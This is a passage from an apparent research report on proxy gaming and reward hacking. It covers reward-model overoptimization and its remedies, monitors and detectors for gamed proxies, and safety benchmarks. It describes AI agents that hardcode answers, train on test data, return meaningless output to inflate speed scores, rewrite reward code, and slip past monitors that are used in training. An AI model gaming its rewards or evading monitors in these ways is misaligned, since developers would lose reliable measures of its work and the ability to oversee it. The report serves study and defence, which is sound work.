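Collecting new comparisons during training may help more than a larger initial set, because they cover the answers the policy has started to give. Gao, Schulman and Hilton estimated that retraining the reward model k times during training would add b·d·log k to the gold score under reinforcement learning. With a = 1, b = 0.25 and d = 4, retraining four times would raise the gold score from about 2.6 to 4.0. The estimate assumes that the constants stay the same in every round, and the researchers left that assumption for others to test.

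### Ensembles of reward models

If one reward model scores an answer too highly, others that make different mistakes may not. Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2023) tested this in *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, using a gold model of 7 billion parameters and ensembles of five proxies. The proxies in each ensemble had the same training data and differed only in its order and in some of their random starting values. In some runs, Coste and colleagues mislabeled a quarter of the comparisons to imitate disagreement among human judges.

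They combined the scores in three ways: the average, the lowest score, and the average minus a penalty for disagreement. Suppose five models give one answer scores of 9, 3, 3, 2 and 3, and all five give a second answer 3.5. The first answer wins on average, 4 to 3.5, because one model scored it far too high. It loses on the lowest score, 2 to 3.5, and it loses 0.8 to 3.5 if the penalty is half the variance.

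With best-of-n sampling, neither using the lowest score nor applying the penalty led to overoptimization, even with 12,500 answers per question. Averaging led to overoptimization when the labels were noisy. In reinforcement learning, using the lowest score and applying the penalty each reduced overoptimization, but preventing it also required a small KL divergence penalty, with a weight of 0.01. With a single reward model, preventing overoptimization required a weight of 0.2, which noticeably reduced performance.

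The cautious rules work only if at least one model in the ensemble gives a bad answer a low score. In *Helping or Herding?*, Eisenstein, Nagpal and Agarwal (2023) found that ensembles did not prevent some kinds of reward hacking, because all the members made similar errors. Ensembles did better when their members were pretrained separately (pretraining is the long first stage, in which a language model learns from general text) than when they differed only in the final stage of training.

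Afrin and Shihab (2026), in *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking*, put a number on the problem. If J judges have equally variable errors with an average correlation of ρ, averaging them reduces the variance of the error as much as averaging

J / (1 + (J − 1)ρ)

independent judges would. In one of their tests, four judges were worth about 1.5 independent ones, which corresponds to a correlation of about 0.56. At that correlation, even an unlimited supply of judges would be worth only 1/0.56, or 1.8. The true figure may be somewhat higher, because Afrin and Shihab measured the errors against yet another model, and random noise in that model's scores looks like an error all the judges share.

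They also prove that nobody can identify a shared error from the judges' scores alone. If every judge adds two points for a confident tone, the scores are the same as if confident answers really were two points better. Disagreement between judges reveals only the errors they don't share, so a developer needs outside evidence of quality, such as a program that checks answers to mathematics problems.

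On a set of school mathematics problems, averaging five judges raised the share of correct selections to 10 percent, about 3 percentage points higher than with a single judge. More complex ways of weighting the judges did not reliably beat the plain average. The language model that wrote the answers was very small and solved only about 3 percent of the problems, so the benefit may be much larger or smaller for stronger systems.

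### Adversarial training

In adversarial training, developers search for answers that fool a reward model and add them to its training data. The 2016 list of safety problems suggested this for learned rewards but included no tests of it. Bukharin and colleagues cite that list. They also cite the agenda when they describe reward models as imperfect proxies, so in this case the link between the agenda and later work is at least partly documented.

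Their attacker is a language model that they train against two reward models at once. If R₁ is the score from the target and R₂ the score from the other model, the attacker tries to maximize

R₁ − λR₂,

where λ is usually greater than 1, while keeping R₁ above the target's average score for ordinary answers to the same question. An answer that the target likes and the other model strongly dislikes is probably a bad one.

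The attacks worked on three leading reward models of the time. In 79 to 100 percent of the pairs, depending on the model, human judges disagreed with the reward model about which answer was better. Each model had a different weakness, and size alone had not made them robust. The one with 27 billion parameters gave high scores to answers that just repeated the question, the one with 70 billion accepted gibberish in the middle of a long text, and the one with 340 billion rewarded answers without punctuation.

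Bukharin and colleagues then added about 1,000 successful attacks to the training data of a smaller reward model, each paired with an ordinary answer marked as better. After two rounds of this, their attack no longer worked. Policies trained against the hardened model kept improving for two to three times as many steps as before. The process took about three times as much computing as ordinary training. The method can also miss an answer that both reward models overrate, a weakness that also limits ensembles.

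A reward model that resists one attack may still be vulnerable to another. Tamber and colleagues combined four kinds of adversarial training and measured how often different attacks on a 3-billion-parameter reward model succeeded.

| Attack | Success before | Success after |
|---|---|---|
| Simple changes to letters and words | 93% | 63% |
| Word swaps chosen with access to the reward model's internals | 95% | 65% |
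| Plausible word swaps suggested by another language model | 99% | 97% |
| Inserting an unrelated sentence into a good answer | 2.3% | 0.03% |

The third attack, which they had not trained against, still nearly always succeeded, though it needed 83 steps on average, up from 49. Training against word swaps also gave little reliable protection against inserted sentences. In the paper's words, "no method achieves perfect robustness for any attack". These results support the agenda's earlier call for researchers to consider attacks whose form nobody knows in advance.

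Hardening the reward model benefited policies slightly. Tamber and colleagues trained an 8-billion-parameter language model against ordinary and hardened reward models, then had another language model compare the resulting policies. The policy from the hardened model was judged better in about 46 percent of comparisons and the other in 39 to 43 percent, with the rest tied. The policies trained against hardened models also moved less far from their starting point. However, the judge may share some of the reward models' weaknesses because it is a language model too.

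*Adversarial Reward Auditing for Active Detection and Mitigation of Reward Hacking* (Beigi, Jin and colleagues, 2026) keeps the reward model fixed and trains two other models. The Hacker searches for flaws in the reward model, and the Auditor learns to recognize answers that exploit them from the reward model's internal activity. During later training, the Auditor reduces the reward for suspicious answers. A Hacker trained to game coding tasks also became more sycophantic, telling users what they wanted to hear, and an Auditor trained in one domain helped in others. This suggests that developers may not have to foresee every exploit. But once the Auditor's output affects the reward, it is part of the proxy, and a policy earns more by evading detection.

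### Limits on the policy

Developers can also leave the reward model as it is and restrict the policy. The usual method is to subtract a penalty from the reward,

R(y) − β·log(π(y) / π₀(y)),

so that an answer y earns less if the new policy gives it much more often than the starting policy did. The weight β determines how strict the limit is.

In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, the KL penalty had much the same effect as stopping training early. The gold score at any given KL divergence was the same with or without the penalty, although the researchers warned that this might depend on their settings. If the finding holds more generally, a penalty determines how far the policy moves from its starting point, while a more robust reward model raises the gold score at a given distance. The two measures then complement each other, as they did when Coste and colleagues combined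 a conservative ensemble of reward models with a small penalty.

*Learning a Pessimistic Reward Model in RLHF* (2025) uses adversarial training to produce a reward model that errs on the low side, and reports that a policy can then optimize the score without a KL penalty. This method relies entirely on the reward model for protection, so there is no second safeguard against errors that the adversarial training misses.

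Other developers train the policy directly on people's comparisons, without a separate reward model, but this does not remove the problem. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found that the curve for reinforcement learning also fits these methods when a language model's preferences replace the gold score. Correcting for answer length, which policies are known to exploit, did not prevent overoptimization and may have made it worse. The comparisons are an incomplete record of what people want, so a policy can overoptimize them even without a reward model.

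### Could the policy and the reward model collude?

In 2022, Hendrycks listed the objection that two intelligent agents will "necessarily collude" once they can reason about each other, whatever their goals.

The word "necessarily" is too strong. To collude, both sides need something to gain and a way to coordinate. The reward models in the experiments above have neither. Each is a fixed network that turns a text into a number. It receives nothing when the policy does well, and it cannot change its scoring in return. The models' errors are ordinary mistakes, which robustness research is meant to reduce.

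The objection is stronger when the judge is a capable language model that can reason about where an answer came from. But Afrin and Shihab cite research showing that language models recognize and favour their own writing. If a policy and its judge come from the same family, that bias could produce the same inflated scores as collusion, without any agreement between the two models.

Hendrycks suggests elsewhere in the same post that honesty and transparency undercut collusion. A developer could, for instance, inspect a judge's internal workings for signs that it represents an answer as bad while scoring it highly. This would count as monitoring. Robustness would still matter, because a judge that isn't colluding can be fooled.

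### Could a robust proxy encode the wrong goal?

A reward model can differ from what people want in two ways. If V is what people really want, L is how they label answers, and P is the reward model's score, then

P − V = (P − L) + (L − V).

A reward model can fail to reproduce the labels, and the labels can fail to reflect what people really want. Robustness reduces only the first problem. Gao, Schulman and Hilton acknowledge that their experiment leaves out the second, because the gold model's labels were correct by definition. Even a proxy that matched the gold model perfectly would only have reproduced another reward model's judgments.

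If people tend to prefer confident answers, even when a tentative one would serve them better, a robust reward model trained on their choices will reliably reward confidence. Since the policy can no longer get reward for nonsense or missing punctuation, errors in the labels become its main source of undeserved reward.

This objection is right about the limits of robustness, but Hendrycks and colleagues never claimed otherwise. They list value clarification as a separate problem from proxy gaming. Hendrycks later said that a fully robust model of human values should be safe to optimize, but that also assumes the model contains the right values.

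Errors in the reward model are also easier for a developer to find than errors in the labels. The developer can find where the reward model departs from the labels by collecting new labels and comparing them with its scores. If the labels themselves are mistaken, more labels of the same kind will only match the reward model's scores, so the developer has to look for other evidence, such as whether people who followed the advice were better off a year later.

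## Can monitoring detect a gamed proxy?

Monitors catch most reward hacking in short transcripts but miss much of it in long ones, where an agent may issue hundreds of commands. The best-tested monitors of 2026 are language models that read a transcript of another system's work and judge whether it really carried out the task. Earlier detectors compared a new policy's actions with those of a trusted policy, and they worked well for some proxies but hardly at all for others. Detecting gaming does not fix the faulty proxy, and a monitor becomes less reliable once developers train a system against it.

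### What a detector has to notice

A policy's score can rise because it is gaming the proxy or because it is achieving the true goal, and an operator who watches only the score can't tell which. A detector therefore needs a second source of information. It could occasionally measure the true goal, for example by surveying a few of a video site's viewers each month. It could also compare the policy with a trusted one, the method taught in Introduction to ML Safety, and flag the policy if it scores higher and behaves very differently.

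Both signs together do not prove gaming, because a detector that flags every successful departure from normal practice would also flag real improvements, such as AlphaGo's move 37.

Hendrycks and colleagues modelled this part of the agenda on organizations that run nuclear power plants and air traffic control, which are fairly good at avoiding catastrophes. Because operators need more than an alarm, the researchers call for detectors that also help them find where an anomaly began and tell a nuisance from a hazard. In cases of malicious use, they suggest that a detector could also switch the system to a fail-safe policy while a person investigates.

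### A car that stops on the ramp

*The Effects of Reward Misspecification* (2022), by Alexander Pan, Kush Bhatia and the agenda's co-author Jacob Steinhardt, was an early systematic study of the problem. They used four environments: a traffic simulator, a simulated pandemic, an insulin controller for patients with diabetes, and the Atari game Riverraid. They wrote nine faulty proxies for these environments and kept a true reward for comparison. Some proxies gave the right considerations the wrong weights. Others replaced one quantity with a related one, or measured the right quantity over too small an area. The researchers varied the agents' capability by changing network size, training length, the precision of the agent's actions and the noise in its observations.

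One traffic task uses average speed as a proxy for short commuting times. Policies with small networks merged onto the motorway, while those with larger networks learned to stop on the ramp, which let the more numerous cars already on the motorway keep their speed. Self-driving cars also blocked the ramps in a later experiment by Laidlaw and colleagues that used the same proxy.

Suppose 20 cars each have to travel 1,000 metres, 19 of them on the motorway and one on the ramp. If the ramp car merges, all 20 average 20 metres per second and take 50 seconds. If it stops on the ramp, the other 19 average 25 metres per second and take 40 seconds. The average speed of all 20 rises from 20 to 23.75 metres per second. But if the simulation ends after 900 seconds and counts the stopped car as having taken that long, the average commuting time rises from 50 to 83 seconds.

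More capable agents earned less true reward under five of the nine proxies. Under four of those five, true reward dropped suddenly at a capability threshold where the agent's behaviour changed qualitatively. Pan and colleagues call these changes phase transitions.

Such thresholds make it unsafe to extrapolate from weaker systems. Suppose a developer tests policies with 10,000, 20,000 and 40,000 parameters and finds that the true reward rises each time. The developer would reasonably expect a further rise at 80,000. But if policies start to block the ramp at 60,000, the true reward falls instead. The developer would see no sign of this in the earlier tests, because none of those policies blocked the ramp, or in the proxy, which keeps rising.

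Not all proxies fail this way. Four of the nine did not get worse with capability, and reward model overoptimization followed smooth curves in OpenAI's experiments. A drop that looks sudden may also turn out to be gradual when developers test more model sizes in between. But a developer seldom knows in advance which kind of proxy they have, and training many extra models to find out is expensive.

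### Polynomaly

Pan and colleagues responded with a detection task called Polynomaly. They trained policies of different sizes in the traffic and pandemic environments and labelled each one acceptable or problematic according to its true reward, leaving out unclear cases. A detector receives a trusted policy with a small or medium-sized network and an unknown policy, and must predict the unknown policy's label without seeing the true reward.

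The baseline detectors run the policies in the simulator and compare the probabilities of their actions at each step. One way to measure the difference is the Hellinger distance H, given by

H² = 1 − Σ √(p(a) · q(a)),

where p(a) and q(a) are the probabilities that the two policies give to action a, and the sum runs over all actions. The distance is 0 if the policies are identical and 1 if they never choose the same action. If the trusted policy accelerates 80 percent of the time and otherwise brakes, and the unknown one accelerates only 10 percent of the time, H is about 0.54. Another baseline uses the Jensen–Shannon divergence, a symmetrical relative of the KL divergence.

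The detector then has to turn many distances into one number, by taking either their average or their range, the gap between the largest and the smallest. Suppose one policy differs from the trusted one by 0.14 at each of 100 steps, while another differs by 0.1 at 95 steps and by 0.9 at the other five. Both average 0.14, but the range is zero for the first policy and 0.8 for the second, so only the range distinguishes them.

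Pan and colleagues scored the detectors by AUROC, the probability that a detector rates a randomly chosen problematic policy as more suspicious than a randomly chosen acceptable one. Guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect detector scores 1. For the average-speed proxy, the two detectors that used averages scored 0.53 and 0.55, hardly better than guessing, and the one that used the range scored 0.71. The range detector scored 0.88 in the pandemic task, but only 0.57 for a traffic proxy that measured speed only near the merge, where the averages scored 0.75. Every detector scored below 0.6 on at least one task, so an operator who did not know in advance how the proxy would fail could not have picked a reliable one.

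A more basic weakness of the comparison is that distance measures difference, not harm. A policy that merges more smoothly than the trusted one also differs from it. As systems improve, good policies will probably move further from any trusted policy checked years earlier, so the detector will raise more false alarms.

### Stress tests for the evaluator

A detector can also test the evaluator that scores outputs. Shihab, Akter and Sharma (2025) do this in *Detecting Proxy Gaming in RL and LLM Alignment via Evaluator Stress Tests*. They change features of an output that should not affect its score, such as its formatting, check that its meaning is the same, and score it again. If the score depends heavily on the formatting, a policy may have improved its score without improving its answers.

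Suppose a language model's answers score 6.5 before training and 8 afterwards, but both sets score 6 when someone rewrites them as plain paragraphs with the same content. The whole 1.5-point gain then came from presentation. This method needs no trusted policy, but someone has to think of the right features to change, and these differ between a boat race and a written summary.

For language models, the stress test achieved 74.2 percent precision and 78.6 percent recall on 1,200 examples labelled by people, meaning that about one in four of its alarms was false and it missed about one in five real cases. For reinforcement learning, Shihab and colleagues report 78.4 percent precision and 81.7 percent recall on 2,156 expert-labelled episodes from 15 environments and five training algorithms.

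The reinforcement-learning figures are weak evidence for the stress test. Shihab, Akter and Sharma (2025) posted the first version of the paper in July 2025 as *Detecting and Mitigating Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning Systems*. That version reports the same two percentages for the same number of episodes, but attributes them to a set of six detectors and does not mention a stress test. The January 2026 revision introduced the stress test and added the term "proxy gaming" to the title.

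Two of the six detectors also require access to the true objective. One of them tracks the correlation between proxy and true reward over 50 time steps and raises an alarm when it falls more than 0.5 below its expected value. This works in an experiment, where researchers have defined the true reward, but an operator who could measure it continuously would have little need for the proxy. Other detectors in the set flag improbable sequences of actions or check whether anyone has altered the code that computes the reward, and an operator can run those without knowing the true reward.

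### Language models as monitors

A language model that reads a transcript can often detect gaming without a trusted policy, because it has some prior knowledge of the task. If a program meant to sort documents into groups contains a list of the expected answers, a reader who understands the request can see the problem at once.

*RH-Detect* (Quan, Opryshko and colleagues, 2026) combined reward-hacking data from eleven public sources and tested how well six fairly cheap language models could detect reward hacking in 5,021 responses from six of those sources. None had been specially trained for the task. Qwen 3.5 Flash had the best AUROC, 0.962. The table compares the five models that judged all six sources. The long runs come from two collections of multi-turn transcripts of an agent using tools.

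| Monitor | False alarms | Accuracy, other sources | Accuracy, long tool-use runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3.5 Flash | 3.5% | 96.1% | 80.2% |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite | 2.2% | 95.9% | 82.5% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 6.4% | 91.9% | 81.2% |
| Llama 4 Scout | 6.2% | 88.3% | 76.2% |
| GPT-5 Nano | 35.3% | 73.6% | 83.0% |

The four stronger models were 10.7 to 15.9 percentage points less accurate on the long runs, mostly because they missed more hacks. Length may not be the only reason, since the two collections of long runs also differ from the others in their tasks and in how people labelled them. Still, agents that work with tools for a long time are the least practical for an operator to check by hand.

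Training a detector helped in some cases but not others. Quan and colleagues trained a 4-billion-parameter model on five sources at a time and tested it on the sixth. Its average AUROC rose from 0.859 to 0.895, but on one source it fell from 0.869 to 0.729. A detector trained on free-form answers scored 0.997 on new free-form answers but 0.445 on multiple-choice questions, which is worse than guessing. It had apparently learned mostly features of hacking that were specific to its training data.

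How well a monitor detects exploits also depends on how much information it is given. *Terminal Wrench* (2026), a dataset of 3,632 exploits from 331 computing environments, compares a monitor given the agent's written reasoning with one given only its actions and their results. Without the reasoning, the AUROC fell from 0.97 to 0.92. With the threshold set so that 5 percent of honest runs raised a false alarm, the share of exploits caught fell from 82 to 44 percent.

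At these rates, operators can waste a lot of work on false alarms when gaming is rare. Suppose 100 of 10,000 runs are gamed. The monitor with access to the reasoning catches 82 of them but also flags 495 honest runs, so about one alarm in seven is real. Without that access, about one in twelve is real. Few operators would keep reading transcripts carefully with so many false alarms.

In coding tasks, developers can also check for gaming by holding back some of the tests that a program must pass. A program that contains memorized answers passes the visible tests but fails the hidden ones. *EvilGenie* (2025) compared hidden tests, language-model judges and a check for edited test files against human review. The judges worked very well in clear cases, and the hidden tests added little. Blatant tampering is also easy to recognize once someone looks for it. In Quan and colleagues' study, the four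 stronger models correctly classified attempts to rewrite the reward code at least 98 percent of the time.

Finding a hack inside a long research project is much harder. Li, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning Autoresearch*, built HackBench from 169 runs in which AI agents worked on machine-learning research tasks. A typical run has 264 commands and more than a million characters, and usually only one command is a hack. In one example, the agent adds the test data to its training data. In another, it returns meaningless text during a speed test, which raises the measured speed from 844 to 1,238 tokens per second.

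HackBench requires the monitor to name the offending commands. The best monitor, Claude Opus 5, achieved 70 percent precision and 73 percent recall, averaged over the runs, and an F₁ score of 65 out of 100. F₁ combines precision and recall and is high only when both are. The next best monitor scored 61, and the other six scored below 53. Naming commands is a stricter test than flagging a run, so these figures are not comparable with those from *RH-Detect*. HackBench also contains no honest runs, so it cannot be used to measure how often a monitor would wrongly flag one.

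Only 41 of the 169 runs contain hacks that the agents came up with themselves. Li and colleagues used a language model to insert the other hacks because agents rarely hacked when their instructions forbade it. The agenda had similarly suggested that researchers could plant hidden capabilities in a model to check whether their detectors find them. It had also called for detectors that locate an anomaly. Li and colleagues may well have arrived at both ideas independently.

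Some monitors read the network's internal activity instead of its text. *Monitoring Emergent Reward Hacking During Generation via Internal Activations* (2026) found that signs of hacking often appear in this activity before they appear in the finished answer, which could let an operator stop the system earlier. The result comes from one benchmark and a few model families.

### What a training record cannot reveal

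Moya, Thornley and Lin (2026), in *Verifier Errors in RLVR*, prove a limit on what a detector can learn from training data alone. They study systems that earn a reward of 1 when an automatic checker accepts an answer and 0 when it does not. The checker accepts every correct answer and also some wrong ones. If p_G is the probability of a correct answer and p_H the probability of a wrong answer that the checker accepts, the expected reward is

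J = p_G + p_H.

Training raises the share of answers the checker accepts, whether or not those answers are correct. Suppose that at first 60 of 100 answers are correct, and the checker accepts those plus 10 wrong ones. Later, 55 are correct, and it accepts those plus 30 wrong ones. The reward has risen from 0.70 to 0.85 even though fewer answers are correct.

A second case could have the same questions, answers and rewards, but with all 85 accepted answers correct. Its training record would be identical. A monitor whose only information about correctness is the checker's verdicts must respond the same way to both cases, so its detection rate in the first equals its false-alarm rate in the second, however long the record is. It also cannot be guaranteed to reduce the wrong answers without reducing the correct ones.

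The proof is consistent with the high scores of language-model monitors because those monitors have additional knowledge. A model that can work through a mathematics problem has evidence about the answer that did not come from the checker. A trusted policy also provides outside knowledge, since somebody has judged its behaviour acceptable. Detecting a gamed proxy therefore always requires some independent information about the goal, and the quality of that information limits how accurate the detector can be.

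### Detection leaves the faulty objective in place

If an alarm stops the policy that blocks the ramp, the next policy trained for average speed will probably learn to block it too. The participant who reviewed Introduction to ML Safety made a similar objection, which is correct but limited in scope. A developer can use the distance between two policies to detect that something has changed, but not to work out that commuting time was the better measure.

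Detection can still help developers fix the problem. When a monitor identifies the command that copied the test data, a developer can remove the agent's access to that data. The first version of the paper by Shihab and colleagues reports countermeasures that reduced hacking by up to 54.6 percent in controlled tests but lowered performance by 9.1 percent. In practice, false alarms and changing conditions made this trade-off harder.

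Moya and colleagues connect detection directly to training. In their method, someone audits a sample of the accepted answers and labels each as correct or wrong. A correction based on these labels then pushes the policy away from wrong answers and towards correct ones, if it outweighs the faulty reward. In an experiment with a language model, the checker's reward rose while correctness fell, and the correction reversed this. The method assumes that the audits are right, which is reasonable for arithmetic but less so for advice.

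Monitoring cannot replace the alignment work of deciding what the objective should be. The agenda puts the two under separate headings, but they overlap, because an audit that exposes a gamed proxy also provides information about how to correct it.

### A monitor used in training becomes a proxy

A developer with a good detector will be tempted to train against it. Let P be the proxy score, let M be 1 if the monitor raises an alarm and 0 if it doesn't, and let λ be the size of the penalty. The system now receives the reward

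P − λM,

which is simply another proxy. Suppose λ is 5. An honest answer scores 6 and keeps all of it. A gamed answer that scores 9 and sets off the alarm earns 4, but one that scores 9 and escapes notice still earns 9. Training will discourage the kinds of gaming that the monitor recognizes and reward any that it misses.

After such training, the developer also can't rely on the monitor to measure gaming. Fewer alarms previously meant less gaming, provided that the monitor worked equally well throughout, but now they could also mean that the monitor has stopped working. Pan and colleagues already expected in 2022 that optimizers would put pressure on detectors. If so, a detector used in training needs the same adversarial robustness as a reward model, and the agenda's second remedy, detecting gaming, depends on its first, making proxies robust.

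How quickly this happens probably varies. *Scaling Trends for Lie Detector Oversight in Preference Learning* (2026) looked for stylistic shortcuts in models trained with lie detectors. It found only mild ones in the Llama family, but the smallest Qwen model began nearly all its responses with "Unfortunately". Many of these responses were truthful, so the model seems to have learned an opening that earned high rewards regardless of what followed.

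Keeping at least one monitor out of training is a precaution, but *held out monitors sometimes degrade even when not trained* reports that training against one monitor can sometimes weaken another that was kept out.

Using a monitor to choose between finished systems can also select for gaming that it misses, even if its verdicts never enter the reward. Suppose a developer trains 100 policies, discards those the monitor flags, and releases one of the rest. The monitor catches 80 percent of gamed policies and raises no false alarms. If 50 policies are gamed, 60 pass and 10 of those are gamed, so the chance of releasing a gamed policy falls from 50 percent to about 17 percent. If 95 are gamed, 24 pass and 19 of those are gamed, so the released policy is probably still gamed.

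A detector can belong to monitoring or to alignment, depending on how developers use it. If it only informs an operator, it is a separate layer of protection, and its errors matter mainly when they coincide with errors in the proxy. Once it helps determine the reward, it is part of the objective, and developers need other evidence, such as audits not used in training, to find out whether the system is gaming it.

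## Which benchmarks followed from the agenda's account of proxy gaming?

Few benchmarks have a documented link to the agenda's account of proxy gaming. The clearest case is *CheatBench* (Phan, Yang and colleagues, 2026), which tests whether AI agents cheat on difficult assignments. It cites the agenda under the heading "Proxy Gaming", and Hendrycks co-wrote it. He had announced two more direct tests in 2023, but there is no sign that either came out. That year his group released MACHIAVELLI, a set of labelled text games, but it mostly measures a different problem.

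A benchmark for proxy gaming could test how well a proxy withstands an optimizer, how well a detector notices gaming, or how often an agent games the proxies it encounters. The agenda's remedies, robustness and monitoring, require the first two kinds of test. Polynomaly, which Steinhardt co-wrote in 2022, tests detectors, and CheatBench tests agents.

### The two benchmarks announced in 2023

In his February 2023 talk, Hendrycks said that his group was building a benchmark around OpenAI's gold and proxy reward models. Researchers have since run several experiments with such pairs of models, but each team chose its own gold model. A shared benchmark could have given every team the same gold model, policy and amount of optimization, making it easier to tell whether, for example, an ensemble protects a proxy from gaming better than adversarial training does.

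The other planned benchmark was for agents that act over many steps. A neural network would label an environment whose true rewards are known with its own, imperfect rewards, and a policy would interact with the labelled version. Suppose a text game gives 10 points for delivering a letter, while the network gives 1 point for any action that sounds like progress. An agent that picks up the letter 50 times without delivering it could earn 50 points from the network and none from the game.

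This design could have tested the view in *Open Problems in AI X-Risk* that, for the time being, work on proxy gaming meant applying other research to sequential decisions. If defences that worked for single answers had failed in such an environment, that would have been a reason to treat proxy gaming as a separate research area.

Neither benchmark appears in *CAIS AI Safety Research*, the Center for AI Safety's list of its papers from 2016 to September 2026. The list may leave out abandoned projects or work that others finished, but no title listed between the talk and CheatBench refers to gaming a proxy or a reward.

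### MACHIAVELLI

Hendrycks previewed MACHIAVELLI in the same talk, and it came out in April 2023. It consists of choose-your-own-adventure games, in which a player reads a scene and picks what to do next. Its creators labelled actions with the points they earn and with several measures of bad conduct. *Aligning Machiavellian Agents* (2025), a paper on steering agents in these games, lists three such measures: ethical violations (thirteen types), harm to wellbeing, and power-seeking.

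The power measure adds up physical energy, money, influence on other characters' wellbeing, and influence on social status. For a policy π observed over k playthroughs,

Power(π) = (1/k) Σ (E_watts + E_money + E_wellbeing + E_influence),

where each E is a total for one playthrough and the sum runs over all k. If the four quantities add up to 8 in one playthrough and 2 in another, the policy's power is 5.

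In his talk, Hendrycks also mentioned a more general definition of power, the probability of achieving a wide variety of goals if one tries, but said he did not know how to measure it. The sum of four quantities is therefore a proxy for power. For example, an agent that learned a ruler's secret would become more powerful, but this sum might stay the same.

He also sketched a way to measure deception. Suppose a character thinks there is a 90 percent chance that the agent will help and a 10 percent chance that it will steal, and the agent is about to steal. The 80-point difference measures how wrong an impression the agent has left, and a difference above some threshold counts as evidence of deception.

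Hendrycks reported that agents would often lose some reward by behaving more ethically. In one early result, however, a penalty for gaining power greatly reduced the agents' influence over capital in the games without affecting their reward, so the trade-off is not fixed. If one agent earns 60 points with 100 violations and another earns 60 with 70, the second behaves better without losing any reward. An agent that earns 50 points with 40 violations behaves better still but earns less, and the designers must decide whether the improvement is worth the lost points.

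Later results suggest that greater capability alone does not make models behave better. *Safetywashing* (Ren, Basart and colleagues, 2024) correlated chat models' general capability with their scores on MACHIAVELLI, with higher scores meaning safer behaviour. The correlations were −49.9 percent for harm to wellbeing, −46.1 percent for power and −53.0 percent for violations. More capable models tended to behave worse, although scores varied little between models.

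#### Ruthless play and flawed scores

An agent that betrays an ally to win a game has usually not exploited a flaw in the score. In MACHIAVELLI, the agent may achieve exactly what the points are meant to measure, and a perfect measure of success in the game would still reward betrayal when it helped the agent win. In CoastRunners, by contrast, a better measure of racing would have removed the boat's reason to circle the lagoon.

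If the designers really want agents to succeed decently, the points are an incomplete proxy for that goal. Betrayal that earns points would then be proxy gaming, because the departure from the goal is what raises the score. It would also fit the definition from Skalse and colleagues, since some changes of policy raise the points and lower the combined value of success and decency. But even with a complete objective, someone would have to decide how much success to give up for decent conduct, and a more robust reward model or a better detector would not settle that question.

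The agenda discusses this problem elsewhere under alignment, as the difficulty of translating values into action. Hendrycks and colleagues ask for diverse environments with realistic moral dilemmas, where researchers can see an agent's trade-offs. MACHIAVELLI fits that request well, and the Center puts it under "Machine Ethics" in its research list. The benchmark and the agenda share an author, but the idea does not come only from the agenda. Hendrycks and Steinhardt had already worked on Jiminy Cricket, an earlier set of text adventures with moral labels, which they published in October 2021, less than a month after the agenda.

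### The SafeBench competition

The Center for AI Safety tried twice to get other researchers to build benchmarks. In *Prizes for ML Safety Benchmark Ideas*, a 2022 announcement, it offered between $100,000 and $500,000 in total, and entrants needed to submit only a short written proposal. It referred them to *Open Problems in AI X-Risk* for examples, but that document does not list proxy gaming as a separate area. The contest lost its funding when the cryptocurrency exchange FTX collapsed.

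The Center for AI Safety opened the SafeBench competition in March 2024 with $250,000 from Schmidt Sciences, a philanthropic organization. The competition's four categories clearly drew on the agenda's four areas. They were robustness, monitoring, alignment and "safety applications", which the agenda calls systemic safety. The announcement describes monitoring in the same words as a summary table in the agenda, and it describes alignment and safety applications in nearly the same words. Hendrycks was also one of the four judges.

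The competition's connection with proxy gaming is much weaker. The announcement does not mention proxy gaming, but it names no individual research problems under any of the four areas and refers entrants to separate submission guidelines, so the omission does not show that the Center excluded the subject. The rule that entries had to separate safety clearly from capabilities could have suited a proxy-gaming benchmark, because some proxies fail only when a more capable agent optimizes them.

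Nearly one hundred teams or individuals entered, and eight submissions won. The Center described the winners in *An Open Letter Attempts to Block OpenAI Restructuring*, a 2025 issue of its newsletter, but did not assign them to categories. The last column below gives the problem in the agenda closest to each winner, which is a matter of judgment in several cases.

| Winner | Prize | What it tests | Closest problem in the agenda |
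|---|---|---|---|
| Cybench | $50,000 | Skill at 40 professional-level hacking challenges | Hazardous capabilities |
| AgentDojo | $50,000 | Whether hostile text in an agent's data can hijack the agent | Adversarial robustness |
| BackdoorLLM | $50,000 | Attacks that plant hidden triggers in language models | Backdoors |
| CVE-Bench | $20,000 | Skill at exploiting 40 critical flaws in web applications | Hazardous capabilities |
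| JailBreakV | $20,000 | Whether attacks get past the safeguards of models that accept images | Adversarial robustness |
| Poser | $20,000 | Methods for finding deceptive models from their internal workings | Hidden functionality |
| Situational Awareness Dataset | $20,000 | What a language model knows about itself and its situation | Emergent capabilities |
| BioLP-bench | $20,000 | Skill at correcting errors in laboratory protocols | Hazardous capabilities |

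None of the eight winning benchmarks tests for proxy gaming, and none fits easily under the agenda's alignment problems. Poser comes closest. It contains 324 pairs of models, each with one consistently aligned model and one misaligned model built to appear aligned, and a detector must tell them apart. But the researchers create the misaligned models themselves, whereas a test of proxy gaming would need an optimizer and a proxy for it to exploit. Other entrants may have submitted such tests without winning.

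### Safety benchmarks as proxies

A benchmark score is also a proxy, since developers want a safer model and the score is the part of safety they can measure and report. In *Safetywashing*, Ren and colleagues, including Hendrycks and Pan, asked how far common safety scores reflect a model's general capability. They worried that a company could train a larger model, watch its safety scores rise, and advertise the result as progress on safety.

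They used results from twelve tests of knowledge and reasoning to calculate the weighted combination of scores that varied most across models, and took it as each model's capabilities score. This score accounted for about 71 percent of the variation in results among 26 chat models. They then ranked the models by capabilities score and by each safety benchmark, and calculated the correlation between the two rankings. The correlation ranges from −100 percent for reversed rankings to 100 percent for identical ones. It is 90 percent if two rankings of five models differ only in the order of two neighbours.

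About half of the safety benchmarks correlated closely with capability. Ren and colleagues treated correlations below 40 percent as low. For comparison, the capability tests correlated with one another at 67.5 percent on average. Benchmarks for the same area of safety often gave very different results.

| Area | Closely tied to capability | Not closely tied, or opposed |
|---|---|---|
| Machine ethics | ETHICS, 82.2% | MACHIAVELLI, −49.9% |
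| Bias | BBQ Disambiguated, 76.8% | BBQ Ambiguous, −37.3% |
| Adversarial robustness (text) | ANLI, 81.5% | GCG, −28.4% |
| Calibration | Brier score, 95.5% | RMS calibration error, 20.1% |

Calibration means that a model's confidence matches how often it is right, and the two calibration measures show how a score can reward something else. Suppose a model gives every answer the same confidence c and gets a share p of its answers right. Its expected Brier score, for which lower is better, is

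(c − p)² + p(1 − p).

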